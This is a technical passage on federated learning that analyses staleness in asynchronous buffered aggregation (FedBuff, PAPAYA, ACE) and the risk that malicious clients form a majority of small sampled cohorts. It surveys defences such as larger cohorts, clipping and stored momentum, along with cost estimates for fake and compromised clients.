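In practice, Nguyen and colleagues also multiply each update by $1/\sqrt{1+\tau}$, the polynomial weighting with exponent 0.5. They still divide by $K$ rather than by the sum of the weights, so a buffer of stale updates produces a smaller step. Ten updates of staleness 3 would move the model half as far as the same ten updates would if fresh.

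With $K = 1$, FedBuff has no real buffer. With $K = 2$, the three clients from the earlier timeline produce three new versions instead of six:

| Minute | Client | Staleness with $K = 1$ | Staleness with $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 (buffer full) |
| 5 | B | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 0 (buffer full) |
| 8 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | C | 5 | 2 (buffer full) |

While C trains, five other updates arrive whatever the value of $K$, because the buffer doesn't affect how long anyone takes. But the server makes a new version only at every $K$-th arrival. If at most $\tau_{\max,1}$ updates can arrive while a client trains, the maximum staleness with a buffer of size $K$ is therefore

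$$\tau_{\max,K} \le \lceil \tau_{\max,1}/K \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A phone during whose training 1,000 other updates arrive has staleness 1,000 without a buffer, about 100 with $K = 10$ and about 10 with $K = 100$.

Client A fills both places in the first buffer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a server can prevent this by waiting until it has made the next version of the model before selecting the same client again. With millions of phones, such repeats would be rare anyway.

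### How staleness enters the convergence bound

For neural networks, a proof usually can't show that training finds the best model. It shows instead that the gradient of the overall loss $f$ becomes small, so that the model approaches a point where no small change brings a first-order improvement. Write $h = \eta_g\eta_\ell$ for the product of the server's and the clients' step sizes. After $T$ server steps, the bound by Nguyen and colleagues is then

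$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(w^t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2F^*}{hQT} + \frac{Lh}{2}\,\sigma_\ell^2 + 3\sigma^2L^2Q^2\left(h^2\tau_{\max,K}^2 + \eta_\ell^2\right).$$

The first term depends on $F^*$, the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and its effect fades as training goes on. The second term comes from the noise of training on small batches of data, which has variance $\sigma_\ell^2$. $L$ measures how quickly gradients change as the model's parameters change.

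Only the third term contains staleness. It grows with the square of the maximum staleness, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, which combines the batch noise, the differences between clients' gradients and a cap on gradient size. Staleness is therefore more harmful when clients' data differ. The $\eta_\ell^2$ in the brackets accounts for the error that local training would cause even without staleness.

With suitably shrinking step sizes, the staleness part of the third term is of order $Q\sigma^2\tau_{\max,1}^2/(TK^2)$, while the first two terms are of order $1/\sqrt{TQ}$. For a fixed number of server steps $T$, a larger buffer size $K$ reduces the staleness part without changing the order of the first two terms, but each step needs more client updates. If the clients can send only $N$ updates in total, then $T = N/K$. The staleness part becomes proportional to $1/(KN)$ and shrinks as $K$ grows, but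 the first two terms become proportional to $\sqrt{K/N}$ and grow because the server takes fewer steps.

Toghani and Uribe (2022), in *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Leaning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, removed the cap on gradient size from the proof and still got a bound of order $1/\sqrt{T} + \tau^2/T$, where $T$ is the number of server steps and $\tau$ is the maximum staleness. The second term falls faster, so asynchronous training eventually converges at the same rate per server step as synchronous training, but this can take a long time. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal only when $T = \tau^4$, which is 10,000 steps for a maximum staleness of 10. The theorem itself requires $T \ge 160L(Q+7)(\tau+1)^3$, or about 1.7 million steps if $L = 1$, $Q = 1$ and $\tau = 10$. That condition may be far stricter than practice needs, but it means that the guarantee doesn't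 cover most practical runs.

Both proofs also assume that each update is equally likely to come from any client, but in the three-client timeline, client A sends four of the six updates.

### Measured speed

Nguyen and colleagues compared methods by the number of client trips needed to reach a target accuracy, where one trip is a download, one pass over the client's data and an upload. Every method had 1,000 clients training at once, and FedBuff used $K = 10$. Each client in CelebA holds photos of one celebrity, and each client in Sent140 holds one account's tweets. The researchers divided the CIFAR-10 images unevenly among 5,000 clients. FedAvgM is federated averaging with momentum, meaning the server carries over part of its previous step. The entries are in thousands of trips.

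| Dataset (target) | FedBuff | FedAsync | FedAvgM | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (90%) | 31.9 | 37.1 | 104 | 231 |
| Sent140 (69%) | 124.7 | 308.9 | 216 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (60%) | 67.5 | 73.3 | 122.7 | 386.7 |

FedAvgM, the best synchronous method, needed 1.7 to 3.3 times as many trips as FedBuff, and FedAsync needed 1.1 to 2.5 times as many. Nguyen and colleagues give a factor of 3.8 over synchronous methods in their introduction and 3.3 over FedAsync in their conclusion, but neither figure matches these results.

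These gains have little to do with stragglers, because a count of trips does not include waiting time. FedBuff gained mostly by changing the model after every 10 updates instead of every 1,000. The buffer explains only part of FedBuff's lead over FedAsync. On Sent140, FedBuff with a buffer of one update ($K = 1$) needed 190,000 trips, far fewer than FedAsync's 308,900. This remaining gap may come from adding updates instead of mixing models, or from server momentum, which FedBuff used on this dataset.

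Buffer size affected the number of trips roughly as the bound suggests. On Sent140, trips fell from 190,000 at $K = 1$ to 124,700 at $K = 10$, then rose to 178,200 at $K = 100$. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On CelebA, the results for $K = 1$ and $K = 10$ were too close to distinguish over three runs, while $K = 100$ needed more than twice as many trips.

A second simulation isolates the benefit of not waiting. FedBuff also collected 1,000 updates before each step, so it had no advantage from taking steps more often. Time is in multiples of the average client's training time, and trips are in thousands.

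| Method | CelebA time | CelebA trips | Sent140 time | Sent140 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBuff, $K$ = 1,000 | 124 | 124 | 228 | 228 |
| FedAvgM, waiting for everyone | 446 | 104 | 927 | 216 |
| FedAvgM with 30% over-selection | 155 | 135 | 322 | 281 |

FedBuff was about four times as fast as a server that waited for everyone. Over-selection came closer, taking 25% longer than FedBuff on CelebA and 41% longer on Sent140. FedBuff used 19% more trips than the waiting server on CelebA and 6% more on Sent140, probably because some of its updates were stale.

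Huba and colleagues used FedBuff in Meta's PAPAYA system to train a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, and compared it with synchronous training with 30% over-selection. They ran both methods at the same time of day on the same population and repeated each experiment three times. As the number of phones training at once increased from the lowest level tested to the highest, FedBuff's speedup in reaching the target loss grew from about two times to about five, and its saving in communication grew from about two times to nearly eight.

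At a concurrency of 1,300 with $K = 100$, FedBuff was 4.3 times as fast as over-selection. Huba and colleagues attribute about half of this gain to more frequent model updates and the rest to keeping the slow phones' data. They recommend a buffer of 10% to 30% of concurrency, far above the 1% that worked best in simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, partly because their system limited how often new models could be written to storage. These 2022 findings come from one small language model at the company that developed the method. The size of the gain elsewhere will depend on how widely client speeds vary and how many clients train at once.

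### Fast clients contribute more often

In a fixed group where every client restarts as soon as it finishes, a client's share of the updates is proportional to its speed. Over a long run, A would send about 62% of the updates, B 25% and C 14%. The server excludes no client, but A's data has more than four times the influence of C's, even if the two clients hold the same number of examples.

Reducing the weight of stale updates widens the gap in influence between fast and slow clients. On average, about 0.6 new model versions appear while A trains, 3.1 while B trains and 6.3 while C trains. The polynomial weighting protects the model from outdated directions, but it also raises A's share of the total weight to 74% and cuts C's by nearly half, to roughly 8%.

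PAPAYA avoided this problem by giving a finished phone's place to another available phone, chosen without regard to speed, instead of letting the same phone start again immediately. Once the system is running steadily, phones contribute about as often as the server selects them, and slow ones just take longer. Its asynchronous participants closely matched the phones that took part when the server waited for everyone, though a four-minute time limit still excluded the very slowest. This rotation isn't possible for a group of twenty clinics that are all always training.

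Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, study the case where fast clients do contribute more. Let $u^t$ be the direction the server uses, $\bar u^t$ its average over the random choice of training examples, and $\nabla F(w^t_{\text{stale}})$ the average of all clients' true gradients, each at the old model that client last used. They split the server's error into three parts:

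$$u^t - \nabla F(w^t) = \underbrace{(u^t - \bar u^t)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar u^t - \nabla F(w^t_{\text{stale}}))}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(\nabla F(w^t_{\text{stale}}) - \nabla F(w^t))}_{\text{delay}}.$$

Noise shrinks when the server averages more clients. Bias arises when the server uses only some clients, or when clients take several local steps towards their own optimum. Delay error depends on how far the model has moved since the clients downloaded it. For FedBuff and methods that apply single updates, Chang and colleagues' bound on this movement contains staleness multiplied by the difference between clients' data. The longer the model drifts towards the fast clients' data, the further it moves from the version a slow client downloaded. Chang and colleagues call this effect heterogeneity amplification.

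Their fix, ACE, stores the latest gradient from every client. When a new gradient arrives, the server replaces that client's old one and takes a step along the average of all the stored gradients. In the three-client example, A and C each keep a weight of one third, however often A's gradients arrive. The bias term is then exactly zero, and the convergence bound no longer depends on how much the clients' data differ. The delay error remains, because C's stored gradient may be many versions old.

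ACE has other drawbacks. The server must keep a gradient for every client, which is as impractical for millions of phones as storing their last updates. In one variant, each client instead keeps its own old gradient and sends only the change. The proof also requires clients to upload after a single gradient step, so ACE loses the large reduction in communication that federated averaging gets from longer local training.

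A variant called ACED ignores stored gradients older than a chosen limit, so clients that drop out don't influence the model forever. This brings back a milder form of the original dilemma, because a very short limit makes ACED use only the latest arrivals and favour fast clients again, while a very long one lets outdated gradients influence the model. In runs of 500 server steps, limits between 10 and 50 worked well.

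Chang and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated clients. ACE reached higher accuracy than FedBuff and two methods that apply updates one at a time, and its lead was clearest when clients' data differed most. Longer delays hurt the other methods more when the data were very uneven, which fits the theory, where the two effects multiply. If anything, comparing the methods by server steps favoured FedBuff, because each of its steps uses a whole buffer of client updates, while each ACE step needs only one.

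### Trading staleness against speed

The obvious way to lower staleness is to slow down the fast clients or send them less work, but this doesn't lower the average. Alahyane and Comte (2025), in *Optimizing Asynchronous Federated Learning*, prove this with a version of Little's law, a result from the study of queues that links the average number of items in a system to how long each item stays. They consider a server that applies each update on arrival and immediately hands out a new task, so that $m$ tasks are always in progress. Every arrival creates a new model version, and the other $m - 1$ tasks each become one version staler. In the long run, the average staleness of the arriving updates must therefore be

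$$\bar\tau = m - 1,$$

whatever the clients' speeds. The three-client example confirms this. Weighting the average staleness of A, B and C by how often each sends an update gives $0.62 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 3.1 + 0.14 \times 6.3$, which is 2 apart from rounding. (The first nine minutes show a lower average because everyone started with a fresh model.)

The server can shift staleness from one client to another, but it can lower the average only by running fewer tasks at once or by buffering updates so that it produces fewer model versions. With 1,300 phones training and $K = 100$, as in one PAPAYA configuration, the average staleness would be about 13. In FedBuff's simulations with 1,000 clients and $K = 10$, it would be about 100, yet the models still trained quickly, so high staleness alone does not necessarily ruin a model.

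Progress per update can mislead as a measure because it ignores how long updates take. It favors $m = 1$, where only one client trains at a time, so nothing is ever stale but nearly every device is idle. Alahyane and Comte show the problem in a simulation with 20 clients, 100 tasks in circulation and a fastest client only about 20% faster than the slowest. A busy client queues its extra tasks. The allocation with the best error bound per update sent over 40% of tasks to the slowest client, so many tasks sat in its queue and the other clients' updates were fresher. Accuracy after 3,000 updates was higher than with an even allocation, but those updates took seven to eight times as long.

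They therefore derive a second bound that measures progress against clock time. In one example with 50 clients, this bound is best at a value of $m$ above 1. With a smaller $m$, clients are idle too often, and with a larger one, the harm from staleness outweighs the benefit of the extra updates.

The clock-based bound also changes which clients should be given tasks. In another simulation, ten clients took 1 time unit per task on average, ten took 10 and ten took 100. The server chose a client at random for each new task and divided the resulting update's weight by that client's probability of being chosen, so that clients chosen more often wouldn't dominate. The table shows the number of updates completed in 3,000 time units.

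| How the server allocated tasks | Updates completed |
|---|---|
| In proportion to speed | 17,000 |
| Optimised for progress per unit of time | 3,200 |
| Evenly | 690 |
| Optimised for progress per update | 145 |

When all clients had similar data, allocation in proportion to speed gave the best accuracy. When their data differed, the allocation optimised for time did better with less than a fifth as many updates, and allocation by speed produced sudden jumps in the loss. The jumps probably come from how updates are weighted. Under allocation by speed, a slow client gets a task so rarely that its update must count about 37 times as much as under an even allocation, compared with about five times as much under the allocation optimised for time.

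## When malicious clients form a majority of a small sample

Robust aggregation rules require the malicious share of the updates combined in one step, called the round fraction, to stay below one half. The round fraction can differ widely from the population fraction, the malicious share of all clients, because a small random sample often has a different mix from the population.

### The probability of a bad draw

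Suppose $b$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server picks a cohort of $m$ clients at random. The number of malicious clients in the cohort, $X$, then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = i) = \frac{\binom{b}{i}\binom{N-b}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}.$$

The numerator counts the cohorts with exactly $i$ malicious members, and the denominator counts all possible cohorts. Adding up the terms from $i = \lceil m/2 \rceil$ to $m$ gives the chance that at least half the cohort is malicious. If the population is much larger than the cohort, each pick is malicious with probability close to $q = b/N$, whoever the server has already picked, and the binomial distribution is a good approximation:

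$$P(X \ge m/2) \approx \sum_{i=\lceil m/2\rceil}^{m} \binom{m}{i} q^i (1-q)^{m-i}.$$

With 10% malicious clients and cohorts of 10, the probability of drawing exactly five malicious clients is $252 \times 0.1^5 \times 0.9^5$, or 0.149%. Drawing six or more adds another 0.015%, so the chance that at least half the cohort is malicious is about 0.16% per round. If rounds are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in $T$ rounds is $1 - (1-P)^T$, where $P$ is the chance per round. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 80%.

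| Cohort | 10% malicious, per round | 10% malicious, in 1,000 rounds | 20% malicious, per round | 20% malicious, in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 80% | 3.3% | almost certain |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.7% | 0.26% | 93% |
| 50 | one in a trillion | one in a billion | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

FedBuff's simulations also used buffers of 10 updates, and training on the Sent140 tweets filled about 12,470 of them. If 10% of the updates came from malicious clients in random order, about 20 of those buffers would be at least half malicious. Smaller buffers increase the risk because each is a less reliable sample and the server fills more of them.

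The approximation overstates the risk in small populations. With 10 malicious clients among 100, the exact chance that at least half of a 10-client cohort is malicious is 0.067% per round, or 49% for at least one such round in 1,000. With only two malicious clients among 20, a cohort of 10 can never be half malicious.

Some aggregation rules lose their guarantee before malicious clients make up half of the sample. Krum's condition, $m > 2f + 2$, allows at most three malicious updates among ten. If 10% of clients are malicious, a cohort of 10 contains four or more of them in 1.3% of rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 100 is 72%.

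*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) applies the same formulas to networks that include satellites, where the number of reachable clients varies from round to round. Maric and Abbas note that a smaller cohort always makes the fraction of malicious clients in a round more variable, but doesn't always make a bad round more likely. With 10% malicious clients, a single client is malicious 10% of the time, while a pair is at least half malicious 19% of the time. They also warn that rounds may not be independent, since satellites in view together once may be in view together again.

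### Does a bad round ruin the model?

Even when most of the population is honest, random sampling sometimes selects a group without the honest majority that robust rules need. An honest population is therefore not enough to ensure a guarantee that assumes an honest majority in every round, though the model may still not fail when that assumption is broken. Maric and Abbas also distinguish between breaking a guarantee's conditions and actual failure.

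They also ran four small simulations with 200 clients, 15% of them malicious. The first confirmed their formula. When each client had a 2% chance of taking part, the malicious share reached a third or more in over 21% of rounds. In the second, the server took the median of the updates, and malicious clients reversed the sign of theirs. The squared error in the parameters settled near 0.01 with 3% participation and below 0.001 with 30%. By the binomial formula, at least half the updates would have been malicious in about 15 of the 300 rounds at 3% participation, yet training still made progress.

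This comparison can't show how much of the extra error the attackers caused. At 3% participation, the server combined about six updates per round instead of 60, and sampling noise alone would raise the squared error about tenfold. Maric and Abbas report no run without attackers that would separate the two effects.

A test of Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with a trimmed mean, gives a clearer example of training that survived when a rule's conditions were broken. Bulyan needs $m \ge 4f + 3$ updates to tolerate $f$ malicious ones. In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and used Bulyan to combine 11 updates per round with $f = 2$. By the hypergeometric formula, 37% of such rounds include three or more malicious clients, which exceeds $f$. Accuracy still reached about 52% under two strong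 attacks. With six malicious clients and $f = 3$, Bulyan needed 15 updates but still received only 11, and accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Malicious clients would form a majority in only about 1% of those rounds, so Bulyan can fail even when most of the sampled clients are honest.

A single bad round can also do lasting damage. When Saranraj and colleagues sampled only two clients per round, Krum eventually selected a malicious client's model. This turned 545,066 of the 545,098 parameters into undefined values and made the other 32 infinite, and no later training could repair them. A server that rejected extremely large or undefined values might well have prevented this.

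Such a check doesn't stop attackers who wait until they hold a majority. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) simulated malicious clients that behaved honestly until they outnumbered the honest clients in a cohort, then sent updates that returned the model to its starting point. With five malicious clients among 20 and cohorts of four, they could hold a majority in about 3% of rounds, which was enough to keep the model stuck at the start even though every client had the same data.

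The harm from a round with a malicious majority depends mostly on how far the server lets one step move the model and whether enough honest rounds follow to undo it. The main defenses make such rounds rarer, limit the size of a step, or add older updates to the sample.

### Choosing a large enough cohort

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients the server has to sample. They start with the extreme case of one client per round. A malicious client has full control in any round when the server picks it, so training is safe only if the server never picks one. If $b$ of the $N$ clients are malicious, the probability of this over $T$ rounds is $(1 - b/N)^T$. With 1% malicious clients and 500 rounds, the probability is about 0.7%.

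For larger cohorts, let $f$ be the number of malicious updates the rule can tolerate. The chance of exceeding a malicious share $a = f/m$ in one round is at most $e^{-mD(a,q)}$, where

$$D(a,q) = a\ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

measures how far $a$ lies from the population fraction $q$. Over $T$ rounds, the chance of at least one failure is at most $T$ times as large. To keep it below $\varepsilon$, the server therefore needs

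$$m \ge \frac{\ln(T/\varepsilon)}{D(f/m,\,q)},$$

or it can simply include everyone. Since $f$ has to be a whole number below $m/2$, Allouah and colleagues derive a slightly larger cohort size that always leaves a valid choice of $f$:

$$m_{\text{safe}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\,q)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

Even in a safe cohort, malicious clients cause an error that doesn't disappear with more training. For a good rule, it is of order

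$$\frac{f}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{Q} + \zeta^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise from training on small batches, $Q$ is the number of local steps and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. A larger cohort permits a smaller $f/m$, because the round fraction stays closer to the population fraction. Beyond a second threshold, the error is already within a constant factor of the lowest achievable, and sampling more clients brings little further protection. The table applies their formulas to 500 rounds with a 1% failure chance.

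| Population fraction | Cohort needed for safety | Cohort beyond which the error barely improves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The second threshold is higher when 10% of clients are malicious than when 20% are, because the server can reach a lower error with fewer malicious clients but needs a more accurate sample to do so.

The required cohort size doesn't grow with the population. If 10% of clients are malicious, 26 clients are enough whether the server draws them from a thousand phones or a million. Doubling the number of training rounds adds only one or two clients. But as the malicious share approaches one half, the required cohort size grows very quickly.

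The server also has to tolerate rare samples that contain unusually many malicious clients. In an experiment with 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues sampled 26 per round and set $f = 11$ to allow for up to 11 malicious clients, although a typical sample would contain only two or three. A plain trimmed mean would then discard the 11 highest and 11 lowest values for each parameter and average the remaining four. They reduced this loss of information by first averaging each update with its nearest neighbours.

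With 30 malicious clients among 150, training on handwritten characters failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57, so it appears conservative in this case. More local steps also improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise in honest updates, which makes malicious updates harder to disguise.

Allouah and colleagues assume that the server knows an upper limit on the number of malicious clients and samples clients uniformly at random. A server that uses the earliest replies doesn't sample this way. The method also doesn't limit the damage in the unlikely event that malicious clients form a majority of the sample.

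When the server can't control how many clients are available, it can wait until enough updates have arrived. Maric and Abbas tested this with a minimum of eight updates. Discarding rounds with fewer than eight removed the spikes in error but slowed training. Saving the updates from those rounds until there were eight kept training fast. But eight is still a small sample. If 15% of clients are malicious, at least four of the eight updates will be malicious about 2% of the time.

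### Clipping changes in the gradient

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that bad rounds will happen and limit how much harm they can do. Their server keeps an estimate $g^k$ of the overall gradient and moves the model from $w^k$ to $w^{k+1} = w^k - \gamma g^k$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. Clients then report how much their own gradients changed as a result of that move. The server adds these changes to its estimate:

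$$g^{k+1} = g^k + \text{Agg}\big(\text{clip}_\lambda(\nabla F_i(w^{k+1}) - \nabla F_i(w^k))\big), \qquad \lambda = 2L\lVert w^{k+1} - w^k\rVert.$$

Agg is a robust aggregation rule, and clipping shortens any vector longer than $\lambda$ to length $\lambda$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly gradients can change as the model moves, so an honest client's true gradient can change by at most $L$ times the distance the model has moved. The clipping limit $\lambda$ is twice that bound. Clients normally compute the change in their gradients on a small batch of examples, and the method can also compress it before sending.

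A one-parameter example with loss $w^2/2$ shows the effect. The gradient is $w$ and $L = 1$. Suppose the model and the server's gradient estimate are both at 4 and the step size is 0.1, so the model moves to 3.6. Honest clients report a gradient change of −0.4. If every sampled client is malicious and reports −1,000, the server clips this to −0.8, and its estimate becomes 3.2 instead of the correct 3.6. The next step is then only slightly too short. Without clipping, the estimate would become −996, and the next step would send the model to 103.2.

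The estimate carries such errors forward, so in each round, with a small probability, the server rebuilds it. It asks a larger cohort for gradients over all their data and combines these without clipping. To guarantee that malicious clients don't dominate the cohort, the server needs to sample $b/\delta$ clients, where $\delta$ is the malicious share the rule tolerates. With five malicious clients among 20 and $\delta = 0.4$, that means 13 clients. For a million phones with 10% malicious, it means 250,000. A few dozen would make a bad rebuild very unlikely, but the guarantee would again depend on chance.

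The proof also assumes smooth losses and a limit on how much honest clients' gradients differ, and it requires a smaller step size when bad rounds are more frequent. Allouah and colleagues object to the remaining error, which grows as refreshes become rarer. Keeping computation low requires a refresh probability of about one over the number of examples per client. With 1,000 examples per client, the error bound is then about 1,000 times as large as with a refresh in every round.

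In the experiment where malicious clients sent the model back to its starting point, clipping allowed training to reach the exact solution, with less total computation than when every client took part. But the task was logistic regression, a simple model, and the underlying method works poorly for neural networks. For those, Malinovsky and colleagues used a variant without a proof, in which the server clips the difference between each client's update and the server's own previous update. On handwritten digits, with five malicious clients among 20, the variant did as well as or better than the same aggregation rules without clipping. Without clipping, every rule tested failed under the waiting attack.

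In later tests, however, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (*Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, 2026) found that the variant was unstable when clients' data differed and sometimes failed completely. Even without attackers, it had the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared, because clipping also distorts honest updates.

### Adding stored momentum to the sample

Otsuka and colleagues restore the honest majority by aggregating over every client in every round, including those the server didn't sample. The server stores a momentum vector for each client, roughly a running average of the client's recent gradients. Averaging reduces noise, which makes a small but persistent bias harder for attackers to hide.

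In each round, the server samples each client with probability $p$. A sampled client updates its vector $v_i$ with its new gradient, and the server reduces the vectors of the others:

$$v_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,v_i + \alpha\,\nabla F_i(w) & \text{if sampled},\\ (1-\alpha p)\,v_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The server then applies a robust rule to all $N$ vectors and takes a step along the result. If five of 25 clients are malicious and the server happens to sample three of them, the rule still compares five malicious vectors with 20 honest ones, although all the honest ones are old.

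The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of a new gradient. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, each vector shrinks by 5% per round, so after a client has been absent for ten rounds, its vector is about 60% of its earlier size. Every vector shrinks at the same rate, whether or not the server samples its client. If only the sampled clients' vectors shrank, the random choice of clients would add noise that grows with the size of the stored vectors. On average, the shrinking and the new gradients balance, so a vector settles around the client's true gradient if the model stops changing.

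The method needs no extra communication, but it has the same drawbacks as storing every client's last update. Memory use grows with the number of clients, and vectors from clients that rarely return go out of date. The proof also requires every client to take part in the first round, which is realistic for 25 organisations but not for a population of phones.

The theorem's limit on malicious clients is also strict. In an example that Otsuka and colleagues give, the malicious fraction of the population must be below $1/(600(1-p))$, or about 0.19% at 10% participation. They call this limit mild because it doesn't shrink towards zero as participation falls. Their experiments used 20% malicious clients, about a hundred times as many, so the theorem doesn't directly support those results.

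Otsuka and colleagues trained image classifiers with 25 clients, five of them malicious, under five attacks. At 10% participation, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds, compared with 0.05% at 50% participation. On CIFAR-10 at 10% participation, robust versions of two standard methods collapsed within the first pass over the data. Delayed momentum trained stably and had the best final accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules. On the digits task, the plots for the two standard methods stop at the first malicious majority, so they don't show whether training could have recovered. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to exploit the stored vectors.

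Saranraj and colleagues tested a similar idea, but stored whole models instead of momentum and used a different aggregation rule. With 20 clients, two sampled per round and no attackers, accuracy after ten rounds was 22.6%, against 53.0% for federated averaging. On average, about seven of the 20 clients would not yet have taken part, so their stored entries held back the aggregate. Every configuration on CIFAR-10 improved with more rounds. Across 64 configurations, most of them with attackers, accuracy fell to chance twice with stored models, three times with plain averaging, five times with Krum and ten times with the median. At very small cohort sizes, Krum and the median, both robust rules, did worse than no defence.

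### Realistic malicious fractions

Large deployments may never face malicious fractions like those in these experiments. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that many studies assume up to 25% of clients are malicious. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million devices to reach that share. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

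They consider much smaller fractions realistic. If 1% of clients are malicious, a cohort of 10 is at least half malicious about once in 40 million rounds, and production cohorts are usually much larger. In their tests, training still progressed under plain averaging, but with 0.01% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. Simple defences did much better. With 1% malicious clients, robust aggregation rules lost less than one percentage point in most settings, and limiting the length of each update worked about as well as more complex rules. These results cover attacks on overall accuracy, not targeted ones.

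The cost of an attack depends on whether the attacker needs real clients or can use fake ones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish real clients that an attacker has taken over from fake clients that the attacker has registered. They assume that controlling a hacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred hacked devices runs the target application.

| Attack with 100 malicious clients | Estimated cost |
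|---|---|
| All compromised | $10,000 |
| 3 compromised, 97 fake | $300 |
| All fake | $100 |

These prices are assumed, not measured. At the same rate, 250 million compromised phones would cost $25 billion, if that many were for sale. This supports the objection for well-protected applications. Mozaffari and colleagues expect attackers to compromise less than 1% of real clients, but say fake clients could exceed 10% where registration is open or the software comes from a less secure third party.

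Fake clients are less effective than compromised ones because they have no real data to imitate, but a few compromised clients can supply that data. In a simulation with 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients, the median as the aggregation rule and 20% malicious clients, the best accuracy during training was 32.8% when all the attackers were fake. With one compromised client and 249 fake ones, it was 13.3%, close to the 10.6% with 200 compromised clients, which would cost an estimated 80 times as much.

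Small federations can also reach high malicious fractions, since one compromised clinic among 20 is 5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. A small federation can also include every member in every round, so that the malicious fraction in each round equals the fraction in the whole federation. The risk of a malicious majority is therefore greatest in open federations that use small cohorts or buffers.

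Larger cohorts don't remove the threat from a malicious minority. Mozaffari and colleagues sampled 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds. With 10% malicious clients, the chance of a malicious majority in any of those rounds is about 0.03%. Yet when the malicious clients were compromised clients, accuracy with median aggregation never rose above 33.1%.

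## How fast or attractive clients gain influence

A malicious client doesn't have to wait for a lucky draw. If the server uses its updates more often than other clients' updates, or gives them more weight, the client gains influence while its share of the population stays the same. Suppose the server uses $r_k$ updates per hour from client $k$ and gives each an average weight $v_k$. The client's influence is its share of the total weight:

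$$I_k = \frac{r_k v_k}{\sum_j r_j v_j}.$$

If all clients hold the same amount of data, the original training objective gives them equal influence. Random sampling keeps their influence equal on average, but over-selection, guided selection and asynchronous training make $r_k$ unequal across clients, and staleness discounts make $v_k$ unequal.

### Reporting more often

Let a fraction $q$ of clients be malicious, and suppose each of them reports $\rho$ times as often as an honest client. With equal weights, honest clients supply updates in proportion to $1-q$ and malicious ones in proportion to $\rho q$, so the malicious share of updates is

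$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{\rho q}{\rho q + 1 - q}.$$

Maric and Abbas give the same formula in terms of each group's probability of taking part. If 10% of clients are malicious and report four times as often as honest clients, they supply $0.4/1.3$, or about 31%, of the updates. For a buffer of 10 updates, the last column uses the binomial formula for random draws.

| Malicious reporting rate relative to honest | Malicious share of updates | Chance that at least half the buffer is malicious |
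|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 31% | 16% |
| 9 | 50% | 62% |

If malicious clients report four times as often as honest ones, they supply at least half the updates in about one buffer in six. A buffer of 100 would reduce the chance to about one in 22,000. At nine times the honest rate, malicious clients supply half of all updates in the long run, and a larger buffer no longer helps. The calculation assumes that updates arrive in random order, so colluding clients that report at the same moment could fill half a buffer more often.

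A malicious client may easily report four times as often, because it can skip the training and reply at once. How much influence this gains depends on the system. In the earlier over-selection example, the server invited 390 phones and used the first 300 updates. Each phone could reply only once per round, so if 39 were malicious and always replied early, they would supply 13% of the updates instead of 10%. An asynchronous server that gives each client a new task as soon as the client replies has no such limit.

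### Why staleness discounts make this worse

Updates from fast clients are rarely stale, so staleness discounts favour fast clients, whether honest or malicious. Suppose 100 clients train continuously, 10 of them are malicious and four times as fast as the rest, and the server has a buffer of 10 updates. While an honest client trains, the others send about 129 updates, so its update is about 13 versions old when the server uses it. A malicious client's update is only about three versions old. Under the polynomial discount $1/\sqrt{1+\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the update's age in versions, an honest update gets a weight of about 0.27 and a malicious one about 0.5. The discount therefore raises the malicious clients' share of the total weight from 31% to about 45%.

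*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) describes a version of FedAsync that weights each update by the client's share of the data multiplied by a staleness factor. Neither factor falls when a client reports more often.

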